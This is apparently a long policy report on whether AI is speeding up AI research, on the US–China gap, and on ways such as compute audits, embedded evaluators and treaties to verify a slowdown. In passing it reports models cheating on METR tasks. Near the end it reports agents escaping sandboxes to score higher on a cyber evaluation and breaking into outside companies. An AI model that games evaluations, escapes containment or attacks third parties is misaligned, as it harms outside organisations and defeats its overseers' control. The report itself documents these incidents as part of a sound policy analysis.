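One way to estimate the speed-up is to start from staff productivity and work out how much it speeds up overall progress. Researchers disagree widely about this conversion, because faster staff may still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress through staff productivity would take a roughly fortyfold uplift, about ten times what it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimated that it would take about fivefold, and interpreted the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold.

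The staff poll implies quite different speedups depending on which of these figures is used. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity, a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's conversion, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's. Even a perfectly accurate survey would not narrow this range, because it comes from the differences between the conversions.

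The alternative is to measure the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. These new methods are an obvious explanation for the acceleration, so it is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

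Another measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Anthropic wrote in June that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But the tests are now too limited to measure the most capable models well. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

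Estimates of acceleration from capability curves also depend on where the analyst starts the new trend. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times for Mythos Preview if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic uses the index, lists two further weaknesses. Most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain, and few models have been run on both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones. At the time, Anthropic accepted that the curve had bent upwards but attributed this to human research, not AI.

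By September, Anthropic's estimate had risen. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's safety testing report for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's November report is the strongest evidence so far, because its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found, because METR's baseline begins at about the time of that acceleration.

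Mowshowitz explains that, using public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument hard to defend. Outsiders who had only public scores could have reasoned well and still underestimated the pace.

METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled and Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling due to AI differ less than they appear to. METR measured the whole acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, which fits Anthropic's "at least 1.5". The remaining uncertainty is large. A speedup of 1.3 times would be modest and perhaps temporary, while a speedup of 3 times would fit a year of progress at the old pace into four months.

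### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how strongly AI progress speeds itself up. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's data suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the capabilities index. With these figures, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

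They then estimated the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. If staff productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, well short of 1. This estimate leans high because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate and staff are only one input to research. But it is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been growing, so it may understate the current strength.

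The answer changes with how fast algorithms are assumed to improve, which is one of the least certain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the same calculation for some of them, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Strength of the loop, with a fourfold gain in staff productivity | Productivity gain needed for a strength of 1 |
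|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at frontier scale | 0.47 | 19 times |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 0.56 | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 0.64 | 9 times |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 1.18 | 3.2 times |

The highest estimate, published in February 2026, implies that the loop is already self-sustaining, but it assumes that research effort is still tripling each year. If a tenth of research spending went to running AI researchers, and that part grew as fast as OpenAI's 100-fold figure implies, research effort would be growing almost sevenfold a year and the loop's estimated strength would fall to about 0.68. On the published data, the loop could be well below the self-sustaining threshold or slightly above it.

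The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this second feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth go to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result depends on fully automating software research, which no one has yet done and which may be far off.

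Several things could stop a loop that had become self-sustaining:

- AI may improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two stages that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI made one stage free and could not touch the other, overall efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.
- Better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Recent work suggests that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale, so an advance found in small experiments may give little until a company has the chips to exploit it.
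- Capabilities may depend on data that AI can't easily produce. AI could then improve quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without improving as much at anything else.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because more of the work is lost or repeated as companies add agents and computing power. Some of METR's findings count against this. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The July research note had concluded only that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration could not be ruled out.

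### What better data could settle

This disagreement would shrink if companies released figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) since 2024 and none on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

Data on training compute would help explain METR's doubling. On the older trends, compute grew about 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, or about 13.5-fold combined. Doubling the pace means squaring that figure, to about 180-fold. If compute kept to its old trend, algorithms would now have to improve about 40-fold a year, four times the highest estimate in the table. Either algorithms are improving extraordinarily fast, Anthropic's training compute has grown faster than before, or the old relationship between compute and the index no longer holds. A company could help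 distinguish these explanations by publishing the compute used for each of its recent models.

The share of research budgets spent on running AI would provide another test of the loop. If companies divide those budgets sensibly, the effect of better AI on research effort depends on that share. Cunningham and colleagues combine the share with estimates of how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. With those estimates and their other figures, the loop reaches 1, the point at which acceleration sustains itself, only if running AI takes up at least half of all research spending. A company that spends 5% would be far below that point, however productive its staff felt. The replacement estimates date from 2023, so new measurements could change the required share substantially.

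Better evidence still would come from experiments in which a company gives research teams random amounts of staff time and computing power and compares their progress. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiments, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would have the usual weaknesses of surveys, but they would address the exact point on which Anthropic and Redwood disagree.

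Current data, even if released, cannot show how strong the feedback loop will be at capability levels nobody has reached. Cunningham and colleagues expect its strength to change, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The METR note calls the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. Capability scores don't resolve this uncertainty, because an AI model's score reflects the research that went into building it, and its own contribution to research shows up only in its successors' scores.

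Forecasts are the only evidence about those levels, and they vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two sets of forecasts concern different questions, and both were made before METR's November finding.

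This limits what progress transparency can do for a developer deciding whether to slow down. It can establish fairly soon whether AI is already speeding up research, and by roughly how much, but not the level of capability at which the loop becomes self-sustaining. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies is the kind that destroyed cooperation in laboratory experiments. Repeated measurements could still give some warning. If the pace kept rising while staff, chips and spending did not, that would be direct evidence of a loop stronger than 1, though by then the acceleration would have started.

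### Who publishes, who checks and what has changed

Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and wants other laboratories to publish comparable ones. Its September post covered AI's share of research, the monitoring of AI agents and the division of computing power, which also bears on what rivals can know about each other. The company warned that the numbers would shift if developers coordinated on pacing. They could also shift because companies have reasons to skew them. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was that autumn, benefits from appearing to advance quickly, but it has a reason to appear slower if its safety policy imposes duties once acceleration passes a threshold.

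Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report as showing that the company had probably already crossed it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

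Independent checking has so far depended on the company's consent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason points to a limit on transparency about progress. Publishing a figure for the pace of progress can warn rivals without helping them much, but explaining what is driving that pace, which is the evidence that would convince a sceptic, could help them accelerate. Letting trusted evaluators see the details and publish only their conclusions avoids some of that problem, but everyone else then has to rely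 on their word.

Amodei has proposed making such access compulsory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November essay also called for companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and for regulators or licensed third parties to test models. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors, except in safety work, for an initial 60 to 90 days. As Diario TI lists them, these principles concern safety and incidents, and none would require companies to report AI's share of research or the resulting speed-up. Enforcing the waiting period would require a measure of when a model is "much more capable", which depends on scores rather than on how research is done. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited reports on the use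 of computing power, which would supply one of the missing inputs to the loop calculation. Some lawmakers would skip measurement, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Publication has brought some estimates closer together. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. After the November report, METR and Anthropic agreed that the speed-up was substantial, and Mowshowitz says many readers moved to shorter forecasts. An outside group's access to unreleased models changed minds, whereas the published figures on code and staff productivity had led to arguments over how to interpret them, even within METR.

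METR's and Anthropic's estimates agree, but both rely on the capabilities index and on Anthropic's models, so they share any errors these contain and cover only one company. There is still little agreement about what comes next. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Two months earlier, the best published calculation, from a team that includes two METR researchers, had found that the feedback loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself. Both can be right about the present, because a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself is enough to double the pace of progress.

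## What can be known about rivals

METR could measure Anthropic's pace because Anthropic gave METR's researchers access. Competitors don't give each other that kind of access, and the US and Chinese governments have nothing comparable in each other's laboratories. How much a developer or government can learn about a rival depends on whether it wants to know the rival's capabilities, current actions or intentions.

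### How far behind Chinese developers are

Capabilities are the easiest of these to judge, because anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Epoch AI used its capabilities index on models up to December 2025 and found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Two of its nine benchmarks used held-out questions, which make it harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers. On hacking and other cyber tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

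In late 2026 the gap between American and Chinese AI models was expected to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate of three to six months for models that anyone can download, and suggested the gap could reach nine months. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* put it at about six months and also gave reasons to expect it to widen.

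These estimates have been steadier than public opinion. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own, and that it had raised questions about how quickly China would close the gap. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release but lagged behind the US frontier.

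A gap in months can also mean either how long ago the frontier stood where the follower is now or how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Published estimates usually give the first figure. A follower seven months behind by that measure would need 14 months to reach today's frontier if it progressed at half the pace the leader did over those seven months.

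The larger problem is that outsiders compare only released models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in April. Until April, everyone else measures Chinese models against the company's previous model. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to its estimate of the US lead, which would make the gap about nine months. The two months are a judgment, because only the companies know what unreleased models they have.

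Better estimates of China's capabilities might still not settle how much the United States can slow down. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fears about China's other strengths matter more than benchmarks do. For example, people point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. If Qian is right, uncertainty about China's capabilities is often not what prevents a slowdown, because officials would want a larger lead whatever the estimates showed.

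### What a slowdown looks like from outside

A rival's actions are harder to see than its models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A company could therefore stop its next big training run, truthfully announce this, and continue most of its research. Outsiders could not tell how much research was continuing, because few companies disclose how they divide their computing power.

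A lack of new models is also ambiguous. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late and that new American chip rules could push it into 2027. From outside, a company that had chosen to slow down would look the same as one that had run out of chips or was keeping a finished model to itself. In this case, people who talked to reporters provided the explanation. Companies with shareholders also disclose some of this information themselves. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Mint.

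American companies can also learn about Chinese rivals from their own server records. In distillation, a developer prompts one model and uses its answers to train another (CNAS 2026). ChinaTalk reports that in February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which was seeking agentic coding skills. In September Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. From records like these, a company can learn which skills a rival is trying to acquire before the rival releases a model, but only if the rival distills that company's models and fails to hide its identity.

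### Why a declared intention is weak evidence

A rival can promise to slow down, but others have a reason to discount that promise, as in the investment game with the extra payoff.

The worked game shows why such a promise is weak evidence. At h = 0.5, a developer does better to slow if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose its estimate starts at 40%. If every rival would promise, sincere or not, a promise leaves the estimate at 40%. If inspections and fines deter three quarters of insincere rivals from promising, a promise raises the estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73%, and the developer slows. Even without a fine, a developer that is seen to break its promise can end up worse off if the others would respond by racing again.

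The same caution applies to boasts. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Mint notes that smaller Chinese companies such as Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. Tang therefore had a reason to sound confident whatever his engineers expected.

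### If the follower's speed depends on the leader's

According to ChinaTalk's December analysis, what Chinese developers would do if the United States slowed depends only in small part on their intentions, because much of China's speed comes from following American work. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Followers can distill American models, buy training data and practice environments that have become cheaper after a few months, learn from published research which methods work, and sometimes steal secrets.

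The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From past trends, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk concludes that China is about six to seven months behind and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

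These figures are hard to reconcile with the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. If the true gap is nine months and computing power explains a lead of 13, drafting wins back only four months, which weakens the argument. The argument is stronger if drafting is worth 6.5 months or more, because China would then be at least 15 months behind without it.

ChinaTalk then considers two policies:

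- **Limits on inputs.** The government restricts companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a large cut costs less ground than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving costs a little over three. A long restriction would cost more, because it would also slow the search for better algorithms.
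- **Release delays.** Companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety testing. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. It notes that this isn't really pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before.

Release delays would also distort public estimates of the gap. Suppose an American company releases a model two months after building it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. The American company then starts waiting an extra six months before each release. The table shows the gap, in months, under different assumptions about how much this slows the Chinese company.

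| | Gap measured from US release | Gap measured from when the US model was built |
|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 7 | 9 |
| Extra delay, Chinese company slows by six months | 7 | 15 |
| Extra delay, Chinese company slows by three months | 4 | 12 |
| Extra delay, Chinese company does not slow | 1 | 9 |

In the last two cases, an index based on release dates would show China catching up, although the true gap had not shrunk. A government that watched only the index might abandon a policy that was working.

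If Chinese progress depends on American progress as much as ChinaTalk thinks, an American slowdown would slow China to some extent whatever Beijing decided. Uncertainty about Chinese intentions would then be less likely to matter to the decision. The important unknown would be how much a follower's progress depends on the leader, which researchers can study without knowing anyone's plans.

If the United States stopped frontier development completely, Chinese developers could still copy its existing models and close most of the gap at something like their present speed. Only after that would they have to make new discoveries themselves, with far less computing power. Their dependence on American models therefore protects the United States better against being overtaken than against being caught. It gives American companies little protection from each other, since several are close to the frontier,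 so those companies' intentions still matter.

### How strong the dependence is

The case depends on how much Chinese developers need American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that they distil because it is cheap and convenient, and that China has plenty of experts who could write training data instead. On this view, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the likely effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed is very mixed and hard to know. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and denies that distillation was responsible.

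ChinaTalk bases its answer on coding, where China is closest to the United States. Customers can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Chinese developers can copy those actions and then run their own reinforcement learning, because tests show whether code works. Drafting could therefore help with reinforcement learning, the stage that the Zyphra writer considers decisive.

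Another objection is that companies with few chips may find cleverer methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread between companies through gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. Such cases show that followers can copy quickly, which supports the idea that they depend on leaders, but not that followers discover more than leaders do. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese innovations reach American companies too.

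Events in late 2026 provide a rough test of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If distillation recovers half the American lead, the gap should widen in 2027. But a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on November 19, and it could also widen the gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the distillation crackdown to affect updates to existing models first and the data-centre rule to affect big new models, so delays to updates would be better evidence about distillation than delays to new models.

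The crackdown on distillation also changes ChinaTalk's argument. Making it harder for China to copy American models would increase the American lead, but would also make a later American slowdown less effective at slowing China.

Chip controls may do the same over a longer period. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips and software, and that Huawei has benefited most. Lin reports that analysts think Huawei's chips may partly fill the gap by 2027. Dependence on American technology is therefore a poor basis for a slowdown that has to last many years.

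### Disclosing how companies use computing power

Some proposals would let outsiders see a slowdown directly. In the scheme that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026 with the AI Futures Project, companies would publish how they divide their computing power, and auditors would check the figures.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the length of the job and the model involved.
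2. **Classification.** It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. It also estimates how many chips are idle.
3. **Disclosure.** It publishes the share of computing power that goes to each use. In the authors' example, 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.
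4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the published shares.

Larsen and Dean would then cap the capabilities share at 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable policy. They say they are not very confident in any one detail.

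The cap would also shorten the American lead over China if only American companies observed it. Cutting research's share of a company's computing power from 64% to 15% reduces research computing power by a factor of about 4.3. By the Institute for Progress's figures, that would remove roughly seven of the 13 months of lead that computing power provides. A cap on shares would also loosen as companies added chips, because 15% of a company's chips after a fourfold expansion is as much as 60% of them today. To maintain the slowdown, the disclosures would need to include total computing power as well as shares.

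Competitors and the public would see the results only when companies reported them. With quarterly reports, a company that returned to full speed the day after a report could go undetected for three months, plus the time an audit takes. It could also hide chips by leaving them out of the log, or label capabilities work as safety research.

In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested a way around the labelling problem. Companies would, for example, use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would only have to check that the work was public, not whether it counted as safety research. Companies would have little reason to hide capabilities advances in that work, because rivals could read them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers to shift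 resources only after automated research crosses a threshold of serious risk, which would require measuring that risk as well as computing power.

### Evaluators inside companies

Compute reports show a company's effort, but not how capable its unreleased models are. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could see both effort and capability. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes a role in which a body such as METR would check that the company follows its safety rules, report incidents in real time and independently assess the models. Amodei compares this to bank supervision in the United States, where officials work inside large banks and have access to their data and staff.

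An evaluator embedded in a company could learn within days that the company had started a large training run, and might see plans that no public document contains. The public and the company's rivals learn only what the evaluator is allowed to publish, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show. Rivals would benefit most from a short, prompt statement of whether the company is keeping to a declared slowdown, and that statement would reveal little about the company's methods.

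Few evaluators are trusted and skilled enough for this work. On a September ChinaTalk podcast that discussed METR's "monopoly on trust", Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If every company relies on one evaluator, that evaluator's mistakes affect all of them. Evaluators in American companies would also reveal nothing about a Chinese company that refused to admit evaluators.

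### Verification between states

Governments could try to close that last gap by treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by a large international group of researchers, argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Computing power is the most promising thing to check. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure it, for example by a chip's memory or operations per second, and only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier systems. The report argues that states could verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or in the near future.

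An inspecting state would need to establish how many advanced chips the other state has, where they are and what they are doing. The number is the easiest to establish. Location is getting easier for some chips, as Nvidia announced in November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Use is the hardest, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model without new hardware. Inspectors would need something like Larsen and Dean's logs, checked by an auditor that both governments trusted.

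A count of chips inside China would also miss much of the country's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to Mint, that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of that power and smuggled chips another fifth. Inspectors who visited only declared sites in China could miss both, and Nvidia's tracking does not cover Huawei's chips. Verifying computing power also does not detect better algorithms, which let a state do more with the same chips.

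| Instrument | What it reveals | To whom | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute reports | How much effort goes into capabilities | Competitors and the public | At each report, after an audit | Hidden chips, mislabelled work, better algorithms |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, current work, some plans | The evaluator, then others as far as the company allows | Immediately to the evaluator, later to others | Companies that refuse access |
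| Verification between states | Number and location of chips, perhaps their use | The other government or an inspectorate | At each inspection, unless monitoring is continuous | Undeclared, rented or smuggled chips, better algorithms |

### Legal and strategic obstacles

American companies that want to slow down together face antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, and judge others by weighing their benefits against their harms. A court could put an agreement to slow AI development in the first group, and would then be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. Companies take less legal risk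 if they invest jointly in safety research and each set their own timetable.

The same obstacle doesn't apply to a company that admits evaluators on its own, because it makes no agreement with competitors. It is therefore easier for American companies to show one another that they are slowing than to promise to slow. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop without an agreement if each quickly sees the other stop, which makes prompt disclosure more valuable when agreements are risky. A government mandate would also avoid the problem, and the AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require a slowdown with little preparation.

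Trade secrets and security limit how much any company will reveal. Larsen and Dean's logs would include information about models and data, and an embedded evaluator would see more. A leak would harm the company and could also speed up the rival that the slowdown was supposed to reassure, since theft is one of the forms of drafting that ChinaTalk describes. States have a similar problem. According to the United Nations paper, computing power is contested because some countries already enforce export controls on it. A list of China's chips that helped inspectors verify a slowdown would also help the United States find smuggled ones, so China has a reason to keep it incomplete.

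Disclosure can also encourage the company or country that is behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model shows how news of a close race can make teams cut safety. Epoch AI describes a related "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that it is possible and leads them to work hard on copying it. News about the follower can also affect the leader, as when GLM-5.2 revived American worries about rivals catching up. Compute reports carry less of this risk than benchmark scores, because a company can use them to show that it has slowed without revealing how good its best model is.

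## What developers and governments said and did in 2026

Developers had few of these ways to observe each other in 2026. Several slowed part of their work anyway, and many more people in the industry said they would like to. Their stated reasons do not always match what they did.

### Why leaders said they could not slow alone

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it might be good to go slightly slower than he was predicting, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Both insisted that they couldn't slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow. In another session, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause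 if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

According to a transcript of The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, Amodei said Anthropic couldn't slow to Hassabis's timetable because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about how fast AI was moving. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of their joint session, Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that AI will match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei guessed that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. Yet they gave almost the same answer about slowing, which is a small piece of evidence that doubt about the technology was not what kept them from slowing, though neither had to act on what he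 said on stage.

It is harder to tell whether doubt about rivals held them back. A developer would welcome a joint pause in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but only in a stag hunt would it slow if it were sure its rivals would too. Nobody at Davos asked Hassabis or Amodei what they would do if rivals were going to slow regardless. Amodei's wish for an enforceable agreement fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because players who only doubted each other would need reassurance, not enforcement.

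Company policies are better evidence than public remarks, because companies write them to govern their own conduct. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Anthropic's condition depends on how far behind a rival is and OpenAI's on what a rival has released, rather than on the rival's intentions, which are harder for outsiders to judge.

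### The July letter

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that mentions both kinds of uncertainty. It says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. It also says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

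The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. None of them promised to slow down or asked their employer to.

Their personal comments emphasized different concerns. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote mostly about the technology, which he thinks society might not be ready for. Dawn Song, also of Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, raised both concerns. He wrote that the recent pace still shocked him, and he asked for much better coordination.

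John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. The letter let people at rival companies see that many of their counterparts shared the worry, and know that the counterparts could see it too, but it could not show whether any company would act on it. People chose whether to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what most employees think. Company leaders were involved as well as staff. Amodei signed the letter, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

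### Pauses that followed incidents

Events in July gave the letter much of its force. To score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The pause was the first of several slowdowns, which the table summarises.

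| Slowdown | What the developer had just learned | Length | Rivals at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Its agents had broken into other companies | Two weeks for the training pause; the largest run waited until August 28 | Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic, August: outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September |
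| OpenAI, September: training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped a training sandbox | No end date at the start | Anthropic and Google kept releasing models |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next model | No new incident | At least six weeks | Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October |

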